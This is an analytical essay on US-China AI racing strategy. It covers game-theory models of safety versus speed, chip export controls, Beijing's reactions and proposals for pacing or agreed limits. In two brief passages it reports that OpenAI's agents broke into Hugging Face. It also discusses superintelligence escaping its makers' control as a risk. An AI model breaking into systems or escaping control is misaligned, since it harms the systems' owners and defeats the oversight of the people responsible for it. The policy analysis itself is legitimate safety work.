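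Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, calls slowing down self-sabotage. Leavy thinks a country can win in AI either by making the open models that everybody builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. China already leads in open models, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. The argument has some force for a country that wants commercial influence, but much less for anyone who thinks the first superintelligence might escape its makers' control, because Leavy doesn't explain why arriving first would help in that case.

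*ModelTalk* also discusses the loss of cancer cures from an eighteen-month pause, which would hurt patients whoever is ahead. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is broadly sympathetic to slowing down, but warns that international limits tend to concentrate power and that unwise ones could cede ground to authoritarian governments. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for IFP, Fist and Khan want Washington to prepare the means for a slowdown, without calling for one now. They favor policies that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated.

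Companies can have commercial reasons to support regulation as well as to oppose it. A law that slowed every company equally would preserve the ranking, with Anthropic near the top, and Amodei writes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage. Companies that oppose regulation have a longer record of invoking competition with China to serve their own interests. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument back to Mark Zuckerberg, who warned the Senate in 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, that restrictions would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Some people who make the argument plainly believe it, but it can be made whatever the size of the lead, so it doesn't help determine when a lead would be big enough.

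David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, argued against giving up any of the US lead. Rodriguez's *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Several people in Washington told Qian that stricter controls would put the country further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. She doesn't expect one to emerge, because she thinks the fear of losing to China doesn't come from the measured gap and so won't go away if the gap widens.

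Congress could deal with part of this by passing a law in advance that requires a wait once a model reaches a given level of ability. Officials would then not have to decide each time whether the lead was large enough to wait, and outsiders could check whether companies had obeyed. A president who wanted to skip the wait would have to publicly ask Congress to change the law, just after a model had reached a level that Congress had called dangerous.

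## What game-theory models say about leads and risk

A law that made American labs wait would not bind Chinese ones, so its effect on risk would depend on how China reacted to the delay. Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations, in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have used it to build several models of a race for advanced AI. The models contain almost no data about the United States or China. Their conclusions are derived from assumptions, and their conclusions about leads differ mainly because those assumptions differ.

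### Dividing the lead by the enmity

Most later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is s, the AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

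Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, or how much it hates to lose. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team with enmity 0.4 would accept up to a 40% chance of disaster to win rather than let its rival succeed safely.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard has two options.

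- It can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then almost s − Δ.
- It can stay behind and hope that the leader's AI works. Its expected payoff is then s(1 − e).

The laggard stays behind as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e, where s is the leader's safety level, e is the enmity and Δ is the lead. If the leader took more care than this, it would lose the race, and if it took less, it would run a needless risk. It therefore sets its safety level at Δ/e, or at 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity.

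With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If export controls raise the coalition's lead to 0.3 but also make its rivals more hostile, so that enmity rises to 0.8, safety falls to 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and the chance of disaster rises to 62.5% despite the longer lead.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the enmity between the United States and China. Whatever the true values, a policy reduces the danger only if it raises the lead by a larger percentage than it raises enmity. The exception is when the leader is already completely safe. In the example the lead grew by half, so the controls would have helped if enmity had stayed below 0.6.

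The model can also measure leads and precautions in months. The number of months a leader can spend on precautions is its lead divided by the enmity, up to whatever complete safety requires. With a lead of seven months and enmity of 1, it can spend seven months. With enmity of 0.4, it can spend seventeen and a half, because the laggard also slows down, by ten and a half months. A laggard with low enmity would rather lose to a careful rival than win by being reckless. The usual assumption that a coalition can slow down by no more than its lead is therefore this model's worst case, in which the laggard takes no precautions.

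Underestimating the rival's enmity could greatly raise the risk of disaster. Suppose the leader in the first example chooses a safety level of 0.5 because it thinks its rival's enmity is 0.4, when it is actually 0.5. The laggard then expects a payoff of 0.25 from staying behind and almost 0.3 from overtaking, so it overtakes, and the chance of disaster rises to just over 70%. A leader that is unsure of its rival's enmity therefore has reason to choose a lower safety level than the formula recommends.

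A leading lab also has more than one rival, and the same reasoning applies to each. Suppose an American lab is seven months ahead of China, with enmity of 0.4, and two weeks ahead of another American lab, with enmity of only 0.1. Its lead over China would allow seventeen months of precautions, but its lead over the domestic rival would allow only five.

### Information, luck and the number of teams

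In practice, rivals don't know each other's capabilities exactly. Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the danger when each team knows only its own capability, and when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The table applies their formulas to teams with enmity 1 whose capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 2.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
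|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous in this model because teams can see when cutting corners is to their advantage. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners even if both are very capable. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. At low enmity, public knowledge of capabilities may instead be safer than private knowledge.

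More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case, adding teams makes it more likely that a strong and therefore careful team wins. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. They find that spreading the same total over more firms leads the industry to put more of it into speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe. They also find that above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching human-level AI to leave them worse off.

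In the 2013 model the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m(k₁−k₂))), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A score 0.2 higher gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88% chance when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one, in which the leader's safety is the lead divided by the enmity.

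A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety adds more to the chance of winning. The role of luck also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In a simulation with enmity 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that it was only when m, which measures decisiveness, was above about 6. In less decisive races, public knowledge reduces the danger because states that discover a large gap compete less.

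They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American government could predict roughly how long a bomb would take, and it put speed ahead of safety. The United States had also entered the war by then, which weakens the example, because war would have raised enmity whatever the physicists knew. AI progress follows compute fairly predictably, which suggests a decisive race, but the winner is harder to predict because a leader is easy to copy.

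Two of their extensions are directly relevant to the strategy. In the first, the loser's precautions also affect the danger, as they would if both sides tested risky systems. Each side then takes less care because it gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. In the second, democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do. Democracies are then more careful, but a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. Even if the coalition is the more careful side, the race would make it less careful.

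A longer lead can also make the laggard more reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version found that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses a similar model in which the laggard can agree to give up one technology if the leader shares other discoveries. When being ahead is very valuable, this bargain can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow.

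*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a result that agrees with the models, in which the side that is behind takes fewer precautions. The experiment used a simplified laboratory race, which is very different from a decision in Beijing.

### Four worlds

In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that limit. Two states each choose to race or to pause, and racing carries a 15% chance that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe. A "pause" in this model means careful development, because even if both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is a loss of C, which can be far larger than 1. The size of the winner's advantage, W, serves the same purpose as enmity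 in the 2013 model. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

Four worlds are possible, depending on which outcomes are stable, meaning that neither state would gain by changing its choice alone.

- **Preemption:** both states race.
- **Trust:** both would pause if they expected the other to, but both will race if they don't.
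- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races.
- **Safe Harmony:** both pause.

The paper's formulas show how a lead moves states between these worlds. The table assumes that the winner takes everything (W = 1) and that there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. The lead in the last column is 0.2, a third more than a state gains by racing while its rival pauses.

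| Cost of a catastrophe (C) | No lead | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

When C is 5, the lead works as supporters of the strategy hope. The leader is willing to pause whatever its rival does, and the laggard, knowing this, pauses too. When C is 2, the lead prevents a possible agreement. Two equal states could both pause if they trusted each other, but a laggard that expects to lose a careful race has more to gain from a reckless one.

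Subversion is still much better than Preemption. With a lead of 0.2, the paused leader wins 62% of the time. The laggard wins the other 38%, and 15% of its wins end in catastrophe, so the overall risk of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced.

A coalition that gets ahead and then slows down while China carries on is in Subversion, hoping China will eventually join it in Safe Harmony. A government that wants the lead for its own sake and never slows down is in Preemption, however far ahead it is. Which world today's race belongs to depends on how bad each government thinks a loss of control would be. If both think it would be about twice as bad as a safe win would be good, they might be racing only because neither trusts the other. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have come to see a loss of control as worse since 2023. Their evidence is mostly expert statements,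 polls and the founding of safety institutes, and they take little account of governments' retreat from safety in 2025.

### When greater danger doesn't deter

In the four-worlds model, a high enough cost of catastrophe always persuades both states to pause. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference at all. Two states are deciding when to deploy a powerful AI. Suppose that the winner takes everything, the prize is worth V, deployment costs I, the AI is safe with probability π, and a catastrophe costs each side D. The two payoffs are:

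- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same whether a state deploys first or waits, so it cancels out, and a state deploys whenever πV is greater than I. Let V be 20, I be 10, π be 0.8 and D be 100. Deploying first gives 16 − 20 − 10, or −14, and waiting gives −20, so both states deploy even though they expect a loss. If D doubles, the payoffs become −34 and −40, and both states still deploy. Tan calls the set of cases in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it grows as D grows.

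The algebra is correct, but the conclusion assumes that if one state waits, the other is certain to deploy an equally dangerous system. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability q, and that otherwise nothing happens. Waiting then gives −20q, which is better than −14 whenever q is below 70%. If D doubles, waiting is better whenever q is below 85%. So if a government has any doubt that its rival will deploy, a large enough danger will deter it, and the doubt needed shrinks as the danger grows. Tan's result applies only to a government that is certain its rival will deploy.

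Tan's "saviour's trap" is closer to the coalition's own reasoning. A state that believes its AI is safer than its rival's has an extra incentive to deploy first, equal to D times the difference in safety. If it puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 60%, the extra incentive is 20 in the example, and the state would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. Because this incentive grows with D, greater danger speeds up the race. Tan cites the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning.

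Whether this is a trap depends on whether the rival is more dangerous and will deploy. If so, going first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 20%. But both sides can believe they are the more careful one, even though at least one must be wrong.

Tan's model also offers some support for a lead. If inspection proved that the rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could wait until its system was safe enough to be worth deploying, without worrying about coming second. Tan expects the race to resume as the laggard approaches the finish, and proposes sharing the prize to prevent this. In the example, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize would remove the suicide region. Amodei's "carrot", a share of AI's benefits, would have a similar effect if the coalition offered it to China early and China believed the offer.

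The model also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, but OpenAI's pause lasted only a few weeks.

### When rivals can watch and respond

Tan treats deployment as a single decision at the end of the race. Real companies and governments change speed many times and can react to each other, which gives them a way to enforce restraint. In September 2026 the economists Fudenberg and Koh published a model of this, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, partly in response to Amodei's call for pacing. In the model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Disaster becomes possible only once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits.

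A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Suppose being ahead of safety research brings a constant rate of disaster, λ. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with safety research, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but disaster never happens. Comparing the extra growth from racing with the risk of disaster gives three cases.

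- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is worth the risk even when both firms do it, and no agreement to pace can last.
- If λ is above that but no higher than (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable. Each firm paces if it expects the other to respond in kind.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.

When α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at nine tenths of top speed, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that slow to match it give up less growth. In this model, funding safety research makes companies more likely to restrain themselves.

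In the model's pacing equilibrium, a leader that slows down gives up its whole lead, because the follower keeps racing until it catches up. Both then pace together. Slowing down benefits the leader only if the follower does become careful. In one example where the rival never slows down, a leader that does gets a payoff of 0.3396, against 0.3448 for racing from the start. If safety research is too far behind, the leader doesn't slow down at all.

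In this model, greater hostility (a larger β, meaning that a rival's progress hurts more) lets pacing last at lower levels of danger, because a return to racing becomes a worse punishment. In the 2013 model, enmity always makes the race more dangerous. The results differ because teams in the older model choose only once and can't punish anyone afterwards.

Secrecy weakens the threat of punishment. A firm that can hide new capabilities before deploying them can race in secret and build a lead that its rival can't undo. If it did so for three and a half months, about as long as the public waited for a model like Mythos Preview, it would gain almost two months on a rival that kept to half speed. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest outside evaluators who can report on companies' internal models. Their model is about firms, but they think it might also apply to the United States and China.

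An earlier paper by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that a firm that stops can never restart and that only further progress is dangerous. If two firms can observe each other, both stop at a definite point, where the danger of going further outweighs the profit. In one example, two level firms stop when the technology reaches about 3.5 on the model's scale, while a firm whose rival never got started stops at about 1.9. The rate of disaster at 1.9 is a little over half the rate at 3.5. This is the clearest formal support for the idea that a leader with no close rival will be more careful, because it already has most of the market and gains little from further progress.

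If each firm learns only slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. If each firm suspects strongly enough that its rival is a type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both would have liked to stop. A government convinced that its rival will race no matter what can bring about the race it fears. Faster detection doesn't always help, because when trust is moderate it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

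### Which assumptions matter, and which could be measured

The models reach different conclusions about information partly because they cover different kinds of it. In the 2013 paper, teams learn each other's capabilities once and can then tell how hard they have to press. In the work by Fudenberg and Koh, firms keep watching each other, so cheating has consequences. A coalition that publishes how strong its AI models are, but doesn't let anyone check whether it has slowed down, could get the danger described in the 2013 paper without the benefit described by Fudenberg and Koh.

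The models also differ on whether restraint by one side changes what the other does. Tan assumes that it doesn't, while Fudenberg and Koh show that it can if the other side sees it soon enough. This delay can be measured. Inspectors could test how long outsiders take to notice that a lab has cut its training compute, and companies could publish the dates on which their staff first used each model.

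Researchers can also measure how much time precautions take. A seven-month lead easily covers tests that delay a model by a few days, at any level of enmity. If complete safety takes two years, the same lead is enough only when enmity is below about 0.3. Researchers could also make a rough estimate of decisiveness from how often the lab with more compute has produced the better model.

Most of the models stop when the first powerful AI appears, so in them the loser never builds one. Roussel and colleagues list this among their limitations. A Chinese lab seven months behind would presumably go on to build the same kind of system, perhaps with fewer precautions. In that case, a careful winner reduces the total danger much less, unless it can use its lead to protect everyone against the systems that follow.

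In all the models, enmity, the winner's advantage and the harm from a rival's progress are fixed at the start, so a state's efforts to get ahead cannot change how hostile its rival is. The example in which controls raise the lead by half and double enmity therefore shows only that such a policy could backfire. Enmity is defined as the chance of disaster a state would accept to keep its rival from winning. A survey could ask officials for that figure, but they would have good reason not to answer honestly. China's actions since the first chip controls in 2022 are better evidence of whether controls increase enmity.

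## How China responds, and the alternatives to seeking a lead

The United States has restricted chip sales to China for four years. Chinese officials have condemned the controls and restricted some of China's own exports in return. Since September 2026 they have also been talking to the Trump administration about the dangers of AI.

### How the controls look from Beijing

A security dilemma can arise even between two governments that only want to be safe, because neither can be sure that the other wants only that. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote the best-known account in 1978, thought the problem was worst when defensive and offensive measures look alike. Chip controls fit this description, because a coalition that wanted time to test its models would ban the same chips, lithography machines and rented servers as one that wanted to dominate China.

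Americans have given Chinese officials little reason to assume the kinder motive. The Commerce Department justified the 2022 controls by pointing to China's military modernisation, and in Amodei's 2024 essay the coalition uses AI to achieve military superiority. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed a slowdown in September 2026, but also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. If Chinese officials wrongly trusted the coalition, they might leave China defenceless, whereas wrongly distrusting it would only waste money on chip factories. Distrust is therefore safer for them, but Americans can then cite the factories as proof that China is racing.

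Chinese officials worry about American AI for much the same reasons that American officials worry about Chinese AI. The day after Amodei published his September essay, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws on a large scale and that this threatened China's critical infrastructure, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He referred to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

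The security dilemma explains less of China's behaviour if its leaders want dominance for its own sake, because they would then build chips and models whatever Washington did. Beijing's chip programmes began before the controls, but that doesn't show which motive is behind them, since a government might want its own chips out of either fear or ambition.

### What China has said and done

The foreign ministry's reply to Amodei was fairly mild. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI. State newspapers went further, with Global Times calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) lists the three proposals the newspaper objected to: bans on selling chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and better protection of model weights. Global Times accused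 Amodei of wanting to strangle China's AI first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards.

That account is hostile but fairly accurate about the order of Amodei's plan, since coordination with the rest of the world comes last. The complaint about model weights is weaker. A company that secures its own weights takes nothing from China that China has a right to, and the same security keeps out criminals.

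People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) attributes Amodei's call for curbs on China to Anthropic's fear of competition, as some American critics do. China Daily, another state newspaper, suspected that American companies also wanted to please investors. But Chinese regulators share some of Amodei's concerns. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* notes that China's standards agency and internet regulator have warned that AI may go beyond human control. China Daily also called for cooperation where neither country could manage the consequences alone. It objected mainly to China's exclusion, writing that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global".

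Beijing's strongest countermeasure is restricting mineral exports, because China processes most of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets, motors and weapons. It restricted rare earth exports in April 2025 and announced much broader limits in October. At the end of October, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce. China suspended the October limits for a year and promised general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, according to Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025). It also agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies, including Nvidia and Qualcomm. In return, Washington halved one of its tariffs and suspended an extension of its export controls on Chinese companies.

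Trump and Xi have since extended the truce to January. Triolo, of DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expects Beijing to treat any new American controls as a breach and to retaliate strongly by restricting rare earths and the equipment for processing them, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). If he is right, the MATCH Act could cost American manufacturers much more than it costs ASML.

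### The summit and the controls

In May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI safety. According to former Biden officials, the Chinese side tied progress to the removal of the chip controls, and Xi regularly raised them with Biden.

By September 2026 Beijing had dropped this condition. On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met in New York for trade talks that also covered AI. In *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), published by China Daily, the state news agency Xinhua called the talks candid, in-depth and constructive. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, who attended, said that nobody raised export controls in the AI talks. Washington had already refused to negotiate over controls it considers a matter of national security.

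Four days later Trump and Xi met at the White House. They agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry listed eight results of the summit and did not mention export controls. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that Trump had written before the meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control.

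Bessent said in November that the two countries also expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The American rule against renting large numbers of chips to Chinese companies took effect the same day.

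The controls don't prevent talks, and Washington could even tighten them without causing Xi to cancel a meeting. But the two governments have agreed to very little so far. A hotline wouldn't slow either country's AI progress, so Xi could accept one however much he resented the controls. A joint slowdown would be a much bigger concession, because China would have to stop while it was behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told NPR that, from Beijing's point of view, there is an obvious question about what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to compute.

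Chan, of Brookings, attributes the calm to China's growing confidence in its own chips. If so, Beijing may be able to live with the controls partly because it expects to outgrow them, which would be awkward for both sides of the debate. Triolo adds that neither government wants to be seen making concessions, so public silence does not show that the subject has lost its importance.

### Negotiating from strength

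Anthropic expects Beijing to talk most seriously when the United States is far ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in 2024. He thought America could give up part of a healthy lead to work on safety, and then build an international safety regime from a position of strength.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) argues that a lot has to go right for this to work. America must reach superintelligence without China attacking first, then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with bearable losses. It must also still want a safety regime after winning, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator there.

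The talks so far don't support Anthropic's forecast either. The American lead on Epoch AI's index was about 26 points in September 2023, eight months before Geneva, and about 5.5 points in July 2026, two months before the summit. Beijing became easier to talk to as the lead shrank. But two meetings prove little, and Trump and Biden dealt with Xi very differently.

Nuclear history gives mixed evidence on whether negotiating from strength brings a rival to an agreement. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it offered to place atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused, and it tested its own bomb three years later. In 1983, NATO began placing new missiles in Europe, and the Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks. They later came back, and in 1987 the two sides agreed to destroy all their ground-based intermediate-range missiles.

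A lead can give one side leverage only if the other side can gain something by agreeing. NATO succeeded partly because it was willing to remove its missiles in return. Nobody is now offering to trade the chip controls for anything related to AI safety. Greer kept them out of the talks, and Congress is about to write several of them into law, which would reassure allies but leave a president less to bargain with.

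### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), examine the argument for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every mental task. By racing they mean putting speed first, which implies refusing to slow down at home while trying to slow one's rivals. A cautious coalition also tries to slow its rivals but, on the stricter reading of the strategy, eventually slows down at home too. Their criticism therefore applies fully to a policy of national dominance, but applies to the cautious strategy mainly because of the years of rapid building before any slowdown and how Beijing interprets them.

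The argument for racing depends on four assumptions: that AGI is possible soon, that whoever controls it will be able to dominate everyone else, that it matters greatly who that is, and that a rival is racing or will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mostly dispute the second and fourth.

**A lead may not bring domination.** AI probably improves in many small steps, and a country one step behind may still be able to defend itself. To dominate, a state might need to be fifteen steps ahead, which would be very hard while its rivals can steal its models or sabotage its data centres. Supporters might answer that AI doing AI research could open such a gap quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that people would be most likely to lose control of the AI in such a rush, in which case no country would dominate. This argument should also reduce the fear of China getting ahead, which is one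 of the main motives for seeking a lead.

**China may not be racing.** Rendall and colleagues note that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is almost entirely an American construction. The best evidence for this view is that Chinese companies keep giving away the weights of their strongest models, which a government pursuing a secret race would be unlikely to allow. However, Beijing has reportedly discouraged leading researchers from travelling to America, and it has turned away Nvidia chips to protect its own industry. These measures look more like preparations for a long rivalry than a rush to superintelligence, but a government could quickly switch from one to the other.

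**Racing harms the work that would make AI safe.** Supporters of racing answer that safety researchers need powerful models to study, so slowing down would slow them too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next arrives. They add that testing a model for danger helps only if someone can stop when it fails. They list five dangers, including misaligned AI, misuse by whoever controls the AI, preventive war and a gradual handover of power to machines. If each had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. Completely solving misalignment would only reduce this to about 19%, and the other four dangers call for laws and treaties, which take time.

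A supporter of the cautious strategy can accept nearly all of this. A lead is meant to give a coalition the ability to stop, and only a coalition that never used that ability would be racing in the full sense.

Tegmark goes further in *The Hopium Wars*, because he expects the winner of a race to AGI to lose control of it as well. His safety standards would let companies keep building "tool AI", which people can control and which serves specific goals, but would require numerical guarantees for AGI. Regulators already require such guarantees in other industries. A jet engine, for example, must have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour. He would accept waiting a couple of decades for AGI because tool AI could deliver most of the benefits in the meantime.

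The weak point of Tegmark's plan is the line between tools and AGI. OpenAI built its agents as tools, and they broke into Hugging Face. By his definition they did not qualify as tools, but a regulator would have had to know that beforehand. Washington's de facto licensing of frontier models partly supports his prediction that countries will regulate AI out of self-interest, though neither Washington nor Beijing has demanded numerical guarantees. One reader who replied to Tegmark thought the real disagreement was over which is more likely, losing control of AI or permanent dictatorship. Someone who greatly fears permanent dictatorship may reasonably accept more risk of losing control.

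### If the rival races anyway

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out each country's choice as a table of payoffs, beginning with the view of those who favour racing. If both countries hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country is then better off racing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

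They lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race, because of the dangers, and from 4 to 3 for racing alone, because a lead may not bring domination. They raise the payoff from 3 to 5 when both hold back, because the two countries could cooperate. Each country's payoffs are then as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Now the best choice depends on the rival, as in the world that Roussel and colleagues call Trust. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 5p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above one third. They chose the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the exact threshold means little.

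After the first two changes, racing is still at least as good as holding back whatever the rival does, so the whole case depends on the third. That change assumes the two countries can cooperate, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open how likely that is. They also decline to say what a country should do if it were certain its rival would race no matter what. They think no government can be certain of this, since its own behaviour affects what the rival does.

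They do mention that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, which could settle even that case. If the payoff from both racing fell below 0, a country would do best to hold back even against a rival that was sure to race. Whether someone accepts this depends on how likely they think extinction is and how much they think one country's restraint would reduce the danger while the other kept racing.

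### Striking first

A government that expects to fall hopelessly behind in AI may prefer to fight while it still can. Rendall and colleagues consider this one of the three great dangers of an AI race, along with losing the race and losing control of the AI.

The danger of a Chinese attack on American data centres depends on the chances that it would start a war, that it would stop the American programme, and that America would otherwise dominate. Suppose that a war would be as bad for China as American domination, and that an attack has a 20% chance of starting a war and a 60% chance of stopping the programme. China is then better off attacking if the chance that America would otherwise dominate is above one third (0.2 ÷ 0.6). If better defences cut the attack's chance of success to 30%, the threshold rises to two thirds.

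Several things keep Beijing well below such a threshold today. Rendall and colleagues note that politicians tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction. A strike might fail, and attacking a nuclear power over what looks like peaceful research would be extraordinarily risky. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government that saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might do the same. Unlike missiles, AI is also hard to count, so the two sides could easily disagree about who was ahead.

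The strategy's supporters can increase or reduce this danger. Talk of an "eternal 1991" makes Beijing think domination is more likely, and Anthropic's good scenario, in which the American lead keeps growing, is more threatening than a lead that both sides expect to end. A believable offer to share the benefits of AI would make falling behind less frightening.

The danger is greatest in Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips and whose status could cause a war even without AI. Export controls may increase this danger, because the less China can buy from TSMC, the less it loses if a blockade or an invasion stops the factories. China still rents a lot of computing power that runs on TSMC's chips, so cutting off remote access would remove one of its reasons for restraint.

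### Three alternatives

The main alternatives to seeking a lead are an agreed limit on frontier AI, deterrence by threat of sabotage, and talks while the controls stay in place.

| | Would it hold? | Can the other side check it? | What if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed limits | If both sides gain more than by racing | Large data centres, yes; small ones, poorly | A cheat gains ground until someone notices |
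| Threat of sabotage | While data centres remain easy to attack | Only by spying | Possibly war between nuclear powers |
| Talks with controls in place | Yes, while they ask for little | There is little to check so far | Both sides return to the present race |
| Seeking a lead | Until China can make its own advanced chips | The intention to use it for safety, hardly at all | A faster race with a more hostile rival |

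An agreement would have to account for America's lead. If both countries stopped today, America would stay seven months ahead. If they agreed to stop at some higher level of capability, China could keep working until it reached that level, and the lead would disappear. Beijing has reason to prefer the higher limit and Washington an immediate stop, so a deal would probably need some further concession, such as access to chips.

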